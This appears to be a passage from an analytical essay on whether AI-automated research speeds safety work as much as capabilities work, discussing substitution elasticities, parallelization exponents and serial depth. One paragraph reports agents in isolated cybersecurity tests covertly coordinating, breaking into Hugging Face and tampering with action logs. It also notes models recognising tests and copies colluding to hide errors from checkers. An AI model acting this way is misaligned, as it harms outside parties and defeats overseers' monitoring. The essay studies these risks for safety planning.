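Rush's numbers weaken the conclusion about σ even more. If useful code has risen only 2.5 times, Kwa's equations allow a σ of 0.3 with a plausible coding speedup of about 5. Someone convinced that coding can't replace much other research work could also reverse Kwa's reasoning and conclude from the eightfold rise that researchers are writing too much code. Until a company publishes how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use, the figure of 8 is good evidence of a substantial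 uplift but weak evidence about σ.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The choice between a week of thought and ten rough runs involves another elasticity, the one between researchers' labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, that would suggest they could use it in place of labour. On this measure, the elasticity (σ) was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

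But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that computing for research was always a third of computing for training, which could badly distort the −0.10 estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

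Whether other work can replace large experiments depends partly on how well small experiments predict their results. If a run a thousandth of the size can stand in for a full one, a company can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small runs as one way around a shortage of computing power, along with experiments and methods that need less of it.

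### Reorganising the work, and where that fails

A common objection to Amdahl-style arguments is that they overstate bottlenecks by ignoring how people reorganise their work. Many slow steps took as long as they did only because other steps were slow too. Long design meetings make sense when an experiment takes a month to code, but much less sense when it takes an hour. Gustafson's law is a version of this objection from computer science. People with faster machines tend to tackle bigger problems, in which the sequential part is a smaller share of the work. The objection is strong wherever researchers have real alternatives to the slow step. If even part of the eightfold rise in code is useful, labs have already found uses for easily produced code that a fixed mix of tasks would not have allowed.

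Reorganising the work doesn't help when the slow step is a check that no other work can replace. More prompts of the same kind won't expose a model that has learned to recognise the test. Even if the team with the omission problem tried a hundred fixes instead of ten, and tested each on a million prompts, someone would still have to judge whether the test measures the right thing. A hundred promising fixes also need more checking than ten, so doing more of the other work can lengthen the queue for the slow step. Anthropic describes a similar problem outside engineering, where its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

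Cunningham and colleagues show how progress can stall in this way. In one of their examples, training a model requires two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. AI improves only one of them. If each uses half the compute at first, AI can at most halve the total. The resulting growth spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process. The researchers expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, as in making models run faster, and less where they take many, as in designing new model architectures. So capabilities research has some of these obstacles too.

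None of these papers estimated σ separately for safety research, so we can only infer its effect on the gap between the two fields. Suppose slow steps took 30% of the time in both fields before automation, but σ is 1 in capabilities research and 0 in safety research. According to the first table, making the automated steps twice as fast speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.6 and safety research by 1.5. Making them a hundred times as fast gives factors of 25 and 3.3. Safety research could therefore fall far behind even if it had no more slow steps than capabilities research.

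The value of σ may be lower in safety research than in capabilities research. Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits, because breaking one link in a chain can do great harm. By the same reasoning, more work on ten sound safeguards may not make up for an unnoticed flaw in an eleventh. But much safety research searches for methods that score well, as in Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors, and there trying more things is a reasonable substitute for thinking longer. Capabilities research also has a check that is hard to replace, the full-size training run, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would put σ near 0 there as well.

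If σ is near 0 in some area of safety research, a lab gains only by doing more of the slow work. Faster coding helps if the people it frees can do some of the checking. If only a few senior researchers can do the checks, and they already spend all their time on them, the lab will complete no more projects than before, however fast everyone else becomes.

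## What is lost when many AI copies work at once

When a lab's people have no time to spare, it can still add AI researchers by running more copies of a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many copies one company could run, assuming AI systems that do expert-level research at today's running costs. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers, so this could mean something like 10,000 times as many researchers, but they would produce far less than 10,000 times as much progress.

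### Why each extra copy adds less

Suppose the team with the omission problem can think of 100 plausible changes in training, and 100 copies of a model each independently pick one at random. On average, they will try only 63 different changes, so 37 copies will duplicate other copies' work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that duplication matters more in research than in manufacturing, because a second identical factory doubles the output of goods while a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing.

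A shared list would prevent these repeats, since each copy could cross off the change it had chosen. On harder problems, the copies also have to learn from each other's results, spread out sensibly over the promising directions and combine their work at the end. If every copy reads a report from every other copy, having ten times as many copies means about a hundred times as much total reading. Summaries reduce the reading but leave out details that another copy may need.

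A list doesn't help either if all the copies have the same ideas. Copies of one model have had the same training, and if they can think of only twenty of the hundred changes, any copies beyond the twentieth have nothing new to try.

Shared blind spots are especially harmful when copies of a model check research. Suppose a reviewer misses a fifth of the flaws in safety results. Ten reviewers who err independently would all miss about one flaw in ten million. But if three-quarters of the missed flaws are ones that no copy of the model can see, ten copies will miss 15% of all flaws, and so will ten thousand. Averaging the copies' judgements has a similar limit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of *N* estimates is only as accurate as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, averaging estimates from any number of copies is no more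 accurate than averaging five independent estimates.

Copies also have to wait for each other. The serial depth of a project is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If the omission project takes one person sixty working days and its longest chain takes twenty of those days, no number of copies working at that person's speed can finish it in less than twenty days. Copies that think faster can complete the chain sooner, at least where its steps consist of thinking.

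### The parallelization exponent

Growth economists usually combine these losses into a single number. With *N* researchers, the pace of research is proportional to *N*^λ, where λ is the parallelization exponent and normally lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. The economist Charles Jones used a term of this form in a 1995 model of growth, and Tadepalli notes that the best-known models of AI systems improving AI follow his.

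Speed doesn't carry this penalty, which is why one researcher working ten times faster would finish the omission project sooner than ten at ordinary speed. If each researcher works at *v* times human speed, and the computers they use keep up, the pace of research is proportional to

*v* · *N*^λ

Suppose a lab has enough chips to do the work of 900 people, and λ is 0.5. The lab can run many slow copies or a few fast ones.

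| Use of 900 units of labour | Calculation | Pace (one person = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | √900 | 30 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 30 × √30 | 164 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 × √1 | 900 |

The thirty fast copies achieve more than five times as much as the 900 slow ones with the same amount of labour. In practice, running a model faster usually uses the chips less efficiently, so a lab would lose some labour by switching to fewer, faster copies. Even so, thirty copies would match the 900 slow ones at only 5.5 times human speed, with 164 units of labour instead of 900. The main obstacle is that chips can run a given model only so fast. Once a lab reaches that speed, it can use extra chips only for more copies.

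The formula also converts parallel uplift into serial uplift. If AI help is equivalent to having 100 times as many staff, it is also equivalent to having the original staff work 100^λ times as fast, or ten times as fast if λ is 0.5.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecast by the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar calculation that also includes the computing power for experiments. It considers AI systems that fully automate AI research and provide 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and attributes half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. The extra researchers then speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, and the extra speed by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. If all the new labour came as copies working at human speed, the same equation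 would give a factor of only 7.7. Forethought's main forecast uses a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would probably have found the easy improvements already.

### Where the values of λ come from

The value of λ matters far more for a large expansion than for a small one. The table shows how much research speeds up when a lab adds researchers who work at the old speed.

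| λ | Twice as many | 30 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 251 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses an exponent λ of about 0.5 for coding labour in its newer forecasting model. At that value, a parallel uplift of 1.8, the group's median guess for AI coding help in early 2026, is worth a serial uplift of only 1.3. The model uses the same exponent for people and AI copies, although the two may coordinate very differently. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

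Forethought's simulations use one exponent to account for both the losses from parallel work and the limits on experiments, and draw its value from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. For a workforce 10,000 times as large, the resulting speedup ranges from fourfold to 250-fold. Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure of its results seriously.

If λ were 0.4 at every scale, 1,000 average researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times faster. That seems too pessimistic, since one person, however fast, would lack most of a large staff's knowledge. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers would achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times faster, which is quite believable. So λ may well fall as a team grows, in which case an exponent that fits today's labs would overstate the value of millions of copies.

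*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages estimates that Ho and Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI, and gets a very different λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, so extra copies would be worth more than extra speed. That is hard to reconcile with duplicated work, and there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips.

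The exponent λ also affects how quickly fully automated research would accelerate. In the paper's equation, the rate at which software improves is *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ, where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to software quality, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 24% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

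If λ is instead 0.5 and β is smaller in the same proportion, their ratio is unchanged and progress still accelerates, but the same calculation gives about 44 months. Many discussions of an intelligence explosion focus on the ratio, which determines whether one happens. People preparing safeguards also need to know λ, because 44 months gives them much more time than 17.

### A ceiling on useful copies

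Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that even a correct value of λ would mislead forecasters about very large numbers of copies. As long as λ is above 0, *N*^λ has no upper limit, so under this formula enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time. His counterexample is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

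A company also couldn't avoid these rounds by trying every possible model at once. If a model had 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so big that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

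He therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology to the standard model. It includes anything that lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes on it at the same time. So would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and today's tools can make use of 10,000 copies. The standard formula gives a million copies 1,000 times the pace of one researcher. His model gives them only 100 times that pace, because 990,000 of the copies add nothing.

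Better parallelization technology can raise the ceiling, and what happens after full automation depends on how fast that technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

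This makes the historical record less informative. If AI algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, neither the standard model nor Trammell's would predict an explosion from a fixed stock of chips. The ratio of λ to β in Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggests that they improved faster. In that case the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's gives no answer without a measurement of how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change when a lab can add millions of them in a short time.

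The robot factory is a convincing argument that a limit exists, but we can learn little from it about how high the limit is. Ten minutes is an extreme deadline, and the limit might not matter to a lab with a few million copies and a year to use them. Trammell claims only that forecasters can't leave it out. The supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* supports him, noting that economists have tested the standard equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

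### How teams of copies differ from teams of people

Copies avoid many drawbacks of large human teams. A new employee needs months to learn how a lab works, while a new copy can start with the same knowledge and context as existing copies. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that when machines take over from people, these advantages will produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a lab can use. Copies also presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and some economic models suggest that avoiding such departures could help technological progress a great deal.

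AI copies may eventually communicate better than people can. Forethought suggests that copies could exchange their internal numerical states instead of sentences, and guesses that better coordination of this kind might be worth a factor of 3 to 10. No existing system provides much evidence for that figure. If it is roughly right, estimates of λ for AI teams based on human teams would be too pessimistic.

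The main disadvantage of copies today is that they think alike. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He expects this weakness to be temporary, because developers can change a neural network much more easily than a human brain. They could train copies on different material, or let them keep learning from different experiences, until an AI team was more varied than a human one.

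Copies that have learned different things no longer start with the same context and have to explain more to one another, so a lab would have to give up some ease of coordination to get more ideas. Identical copies are probably better for working through a long list of small experiments. But a few researchers who disagree may be more useful than thousands who agree when the task is to find out what is wrong with a safety test that everyone trusts.

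Easy coordination can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recounts how the agents set up a makeshift message board, worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that large groups of agents can coordinate even when nobody designed them to. A safety team that uses some copies to check the work of others therefore can't assume the checkers are independent. Copies can make the same mistakes because of their shared training, and they might also cooperate to hide those mistakes.

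### Experiments with groups of agents

Experiments have found that teams of AI agents can perform much better or much worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, dealt directly with one another, or used a mixture of these arrangements. On a financial reasoning task that splits easily into parts, the best team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, the worst team scored 70% lower than the single agent.

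The study also found that coordination helped less once a single agent was already good at the task, so teams will not necessarily become more valuable as models improve. The overhead of teamwork seemed to do more harm on tasks that required many tools, and errors tended to spread more in teams that had no central check.

Software development shows a similar pattern. Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work on AI agents in which the gains level off or even turn into losses as the number of agents grows. Researchers have attributed this to repeated outputs, a lack of diversity and coordination overhead. According to the review, most studies have looked at either the number of agents or the way they communicate, and few have examined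 how the two interact.

These experiments measure how well a team does on a set task, so they don't provide a value for λ, which describes how the pace of research changes as the number of researchers rises. *N*^λ can't describe a team that does worse than one agent, because it never falls as *N* grows. A well-run lab would leave the extra agents idle instead of letting them do harm, so the 70% loss is evidence about bad organisation, not about the best a team could do. The experiments also show that the penalty varies a lot with the task, so a single λ for all of AI research is a crude approximation. In July 2026 Trammell wrote that researchers had "barely" studied how parallelizable AI research is.

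One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. A candidate is the NanoGPT contest, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The experimenters would look for the point where extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. They could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how far that point moved.

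Progress would also slow down as the easy improvements run out, even if the agents worked together perfectly. We can separate the two effects by comparing ten agents working for one day with one agent working for ten days. If the group gets only as far in its day as the single agent gets in four, the other six days' worth of work is lost to working in parallel, and λ is log 4/log 10, or about 0.6.

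Trammell also suggests studying the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT training. Separate researchers could have found improvements at the same time if each works equally well without the others, but improvements that work only in combination probably had to come one after another. This would be cheaper than running thousands of agents, but the result would reflect how people happened to search, and AI systems might search differently.

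Both tests would measure capabilities research that is especially easy to test because it has a clear score and short experiments. A comparable test for safety research could use Anthropic's weak-supervisor problem, which also has a score. Running one, ten and a hundred agents on it for the same number of days would give an estimate of λ for at least one safety problem. That estimate would probably overstate how well safety research as a whole can be done in parallel, because much of it has no such score.

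If λ differs between the two fields, the same proportional increase in copies could speed them up by very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 in capabilities research and 0.4 in safety research. Thirty times as many copies in each field would then speed up capabilities research by a factor of 7.7 and safety research by 3.9. With 10,000 times as many, the factors would be 251 and 40. Running the copies faster would instead speed up the thinking in both fields equally. A lab that wanted its safety research to keep up could therefore reserve its fastest chips for that work and give capabilities research a larger number of slower copies.

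## Whether safety research depends more on sequential insight

The claim that safety research is harder to divide among many researchers is older than AI systems that can do research. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares a project to build powerful AI of any kind with a project to build "friendly" AI (FAI), which keeps good goals as it improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected the friendly AI project to be "mathier and more insight-based". He thought the other project could be assembled from many pieces and would benefit more from raw computing power. If so, a richer world with more researchers and more chips would speed up the dangerous project more than the safe one, and slower economic growth would give friendly AI a better chance.

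The argument depends on how ideas build on each other. Suppose a project needs five ideas, A to E, and each takes one team two years.

| Dependence | Order of work | One team | Five teams | One team working ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea needs the last | A, then B, then C, then D, then E | 10 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| No idea needs another | A, B, C, D and E in any order | 10 years | 2 years | 1 year |

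Both projects require ten team-years of work, but the first has a serial depth of ten years and the second has a serial depth of two. Yudkowsky thought friendly AI was more like the first.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post that the conclusion about economic growth required five claims to all be true. He saw no case for giving any of them more than a 50% chance, and gave all five together less than 1%. Only one of them concerned sequence, namely that serial depth is the main difficulty in working out how an AI could keep stable goals. Yudkowsky put the odds that friendly AI has insight-heavy problems that are relatively hard to divide at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, or 67% to 80%. So the two were much closer on this question than the 1% figure suggests.

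Christiano also doubted that adding researchers makes a field less likely to understand what it is building. He found it ridiculous to think that adding engineers to a dam project would leave the dam less well understood because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. The comparison works less well for AI, where developers can build systems that perform well, such as large language models, without understanding how they do so.

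### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote the best-known version of the argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering researchers who defended work that advances both alignment and capabilities by saying it helped alignment more.

1. Alignment needs some work that many people can do at once and some that has to happen in sequence.
2. Extra people can't push the sequential work below some minimum number of years.
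3. Capabilities research sets the deadline, and few years will remain once AI is close to matching people in general.
4. The sequential work is more likely to miss the deadline than the divisible work.
5. Research that advances both fields mostly adds to the divisible work, and it brings the deadline closer.

He concludes that most such research does more harm than good, even if it contributes more to alignment than to capabilities.

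Soares illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, and 180 people could do 900 of them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can be done in parallel but each take 25 years, however many people help, so this tenth of the labour sets the schedule. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Shortening that by two years would be fatal, even if the work that shortened it also completed all 900 divisible person-years, because the sequential work would still be unfinished.

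Soares thinks some ideas take this long because they require someone to rebuild a field's basic concepts. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation in a flawed framework before anyone is both skilled enough to see its faults and young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people join.

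Soares's argument also implicitly assumes that adding to the divisible part of capabilities research brings the deadline much closer. A commenter asked whether building general AI might also have a sequential part. If it does, adding to the divisible part alone doesn't do this, and such work does less harm than Soares supposed.

Recent capabilities research seems to divide fairly well among teams. One team can improve the training data while others work on the optimiser or write faster code, and a company can often combine the results. This may be because the field already has a basic method that works. Safety research might divide just as well once it had one, in which case the fields differ partly because safety research is younger.

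### How much safety research is like this

Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. Engineering work is much easier to divide among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody invents a framework, many engineers could work on it at once.

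Much current safety research is experimental, though, and proceeds without such a framework, including the omission project and Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment. Soares wouldn't count this as evidence against him, since he already placed observations of model behavior at the divisible end of alignment research. He claims that some essential part is sequential and that no amount of progress on the rest advances it, which makes the claim hard to test before the deadline.

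The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a deep theory is essential. One commenter suggested that a "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI systems up to some level of ability. Researchers could then use those systems to extend the craft to the next level, provided they always finished before anyone built the more capable system. This plan is also sequential, with one step for each generation of models, but no step requires the kind of insight Soares has in mind. Researchers would have to meet a series of deadlines instead of one, and a company that missed any of them would be relying on a method that no longer worked.

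*The Plan*, a yearly statement of strategy by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is an example of a sequential agenda. In the 2025 update, the first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, which should make it possible to interpret a model's internals in a way that keeps working on new models. Researchers would then look among the model's own concepts for a good target and redirect the model's internal search towards it. Many people build interpretability tools before finishing the first step, but if Wentworth is right, they can't know which of those tools will keep working.

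Some steps in the sequence may also be capabilities results. A commenter on Soares's post gave an example from image recognition. The features learned by small networks trained on handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those learned by much larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Spending longer with only the small networks might not have helped. Slowing capabilities research delays this kind of safety research along with the deadline.

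A further objection is that nobody knows in advance which ideas depend on which. Advice to put sequential work first assumes that researchers can identify it, but they may have to do a lot of divisible work to find out what the sequence is. This weakens the advice more than the argument, because five ideas that each depend on the one before take just as long to work out whether or not anyone has noticed the dependence.

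However, it is easy to overestimate the number of necessary links without knowing the structure. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he accused Christiano of making a simple argument look improbable by splitting it into many claims. He said one could make a moon landing look impossible in advance by listing everything it supposedly required, since some items would turn out to be unnecessary and the list would omit other routes. An ordered list of the insights alignment supposedly needs is open to the same criticism. The history of general relativity has a similar bias, because it records the route that succeeded and reveals little about other routes that might have worked.

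### Dividing theoretical work

People who accept that the hardest work is sequential have still looked for ways to divide it. The simplest proposal is to have many small teams work independently on the same problem. If each team has a 1% chance of finding the key idea, a hundred teams together have a 63% chance of finding it, and a thousand are almost certain to. The chances are lower if the teams all learned the same flawed framework.

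Extra teams shorten the part of the wait due to luck. Suppose every idea takes at least three years of learning and thinking, plus a random delay that averages two years for one team. After the third year, a team that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each month. With ten independent teams, the first success comes on average 0.2 years after the three-year minimum.

| Independent teams | Average time for one idea | Average time for a chain of five |
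|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 3.002 years | 15 years |

The first ten teams save nine years, and the next 990 save only one more. The example also overstates the savings, because it assumes that every team hears of each success at once and drops its current work. In practice, teams may disagree for years about whether an idea has succeeded.

Teams could also start on later questions before the earlier ones are settled. If the first question has three plausible answers, three teams can each assume a different one and move on to the second question. This saves a lot of time when the chain of questions is short, but the number of teams needed grows quickly. If every question has three plausible answers, covering every combination of answers to the first four takes 81 teams working on the fifth. The approach also works only when people can list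 the plausible answers in advance, which may be impossible when the missing piece is a new concept.

A third approach is to give the few people who might have the idea more time to think. Assistants can take over their administration and programming, and expert tutors can teach them a new area of mathematics faster than they could learn it from papers. If a theorist spends half the week on the central problem, removing all their other work can at most double the pace. Unlike adding teams, this shortens every step in the sequence, including the minimum time.

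### Faster thinking and more copies

AI can provide that kind of help too. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace argued that economic growth should make research less parallel. If each person gets more done in a career, one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, and fewer people have to learn the field from scratch. Growth would then favour whichever field's work is harder to divide among researchers. She noted that this fails if growth speeds up other activities but not people's ability to think and prepare. AI that mainly writes code comes close to this exception, because it frees some of a theorist's time but doesn't make the theorist think faster.

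An AI system that could produce the ideas itself would change the argument much more. Soares measured sequential work in calendar years because people do it at a roughly fixed speed. A system that thought faster would shorten the whole sequence, but running more copies wouldn't.

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* (2023) that the world's chips could generate at least 23 million tokens a second from any model that anyone could afford to train. A single stream of thought would be far slower, because a model writes each token after the one before. Finnveden guessed that well-optimised future models might manage 50 tokens a second per stream, so reaching that total would take about 500,000 streams running at once.

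A model's speed advantage over a human researcher depends on how many sequential tokens it needs to match one second of the researcher's thinking. If it needs ten, a model generating 50 tokens a second thinks five times as fast. If it also runs all day while the researcher works eight hours, it does fifteen times as much sequential thinking, and Soares's 25-year pieces take 20 months. If it needs 100 tokens, it does only 1.5 times as much, and the pieces take almost 17 years. No one has measured this token count for theoretical research. Models often do better when they reason at greater length, so better ideas may take longer to produce.

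Faster hardware would help in either case. *LLMs can be faster* (2025) argues that no law of nature limits thinking to human speed, and that AI systems may end up much faster than people even if they aren't much more intelligent.

The other 499,999 streams can still help within each link. Finnveden describes an AI that splits into ten copies, follows ten lines of thought, and then merges them. Merging is quick because a model can read a long text all at once, although it has to write token by token. This shortens the search for an idea just as adding independent teams does, and it has the same limit.

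Faster thinking could reverse Soares's conclusion, because theory needs little computing power. If thirtyfold faster thinking made software progress only about seven times faster, as the *AI 2027* forecasters estimated, Soares's 26 years before general AI would shrink to about 3.7 years, while 25 years of pure theory would take ten months at the full thirtyfold speed. Adding copies instead would tend to favour capabilities research, if safety theory is harder to split into parallel work.

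This reversal requires fast AI theorists to arrive while there is still time to use them. Soares expected only a handful of years between early general AI and the deadline, and part of that time could pass with AI that mainly helps with divisible work, before any system can do the theory. The chain would also slow to human speed if people insisted on checking each idea, which they might well do because nobody would yet have the theory meant to make AI trustworthy.

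Part of Soares's 25 years comes from the turnover of human generations. AI might avoid this delay, because a company can train a new model in months instead of waiting decades for new researchers. But a model trained on the existing literature would learn the existing framework too, so it wouldn't necessarily bring a fresh view of the problem.

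## Experiments that take time however many chips there are

A fast AI theorist may need only time to think, but most AI research also needs experiments. Each experiment uses computing, which labs measure in chip-hours, and takes calendar time. A run on 100 chips for 72 hours and a run on 7,200 chips for one hour both use 7,200 chip-hours, but the second finishes almost three days sooner. A lab that is short of chip-hours can buy more chips, but extra chips save calendar time only if the lab can divide a single experiment among them.

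Suppose a team needs ten experiments that take three days each, and designs each one from the result of the last. The experiments alone take thirty days, which is the project's serial depth. If the researchers also spend a day on each design, the project takes forty days. Even an AI system that designed experiments instantly would only cut this to thirty days, a speedup of 1.33. If the experiments didn't depend on each other, ten times as many chips would let the team finish them all in three days.

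With enough chips, the team could also start later experiments before the earlier results are in, as theorists can with open questions. If each experiment has two possible outcomes that call for different next experiments, seven simultaneous runs cover every possibility for three consecutive experiments. The whole project would then take twelve days and 22 runs. Finishing it in three days would take 1,023 runs, and nearly all of them would be wasted.

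### How far extra chips can shorten one run

Training a model takes many steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program uses the errors to adjust the model's parameters. The next step can't start until that adjustment is made. Extra chips can process a larger batch in the same time, which gives a more reliable estimate of the right adjustment, so the model needs fewer steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-recognition model whose training time fell from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256, with no loss of accuracy.

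The gain runs out once the estimate is already reliable. A standard formula for the number of steps is

*K* = *K*min (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

Here *B* is the batch size, *K*min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and *B*crit is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice that many steps. The total data used is the number of steps times the batch size. If the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size, each step takes the same time, and the formula gives the following tradeoff.

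| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Training time (minimum = 1) | Computing used (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

A team that already trains at the critical size could therefore use ten times as many chips to cut the time its ten experiments take from 30 days to 16.5, but no number of chips would cut it below 15.

Li and colleagues tested larger batches in reinforcement learning, where a language model generates answers and learns from their scores. They kept the hardware fixed, so their results show how efficiently a given set of chips can work. Larger batches reached a target score up to 29% sooner, but a batch sixteen times the original size took longer than the original. Increasing the batch size during training also helps, because the critical batch size grows as a model improves. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*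 (2025), a run with small batches at first and larger ones later needed 43% fewer steps than a small-batch run and produced a slightly better model. Using large batches throughout cut the number of steps by 75% but produced a worse model.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that a signal has to pass through a model's layers one after another, and that sending data between chips takes at least a few microseconds. By Amdahl's law, these delays would set a minimum length for a training run even if batches could grow without limit. Runs in 2024 were still far from that minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run could use about 100 times as much computing as the largest run of the time before the chips became much less efficient. So the biggest runs probably take months mainly because companies have a limited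 number of chips and want the best model those chips can produce.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the workforce in Forethought's forecast, with 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. In this scenario, the AI researchers had their own chips, and the supply of chips for experiments kept growing as before. Most interviewees said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

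The table turns their answers into speedups. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | A past project of their own | AI progress overall | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 10 times |
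| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

All of these are small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. But the researchers differ greatly on how much to expect from smaller experiments, which seems to explain part of their disagreement about the total. The two who expected the most thought their own project would have gone about ten times faster, while the one who expected 5% thought theirs would have gone 1.5 times faster.

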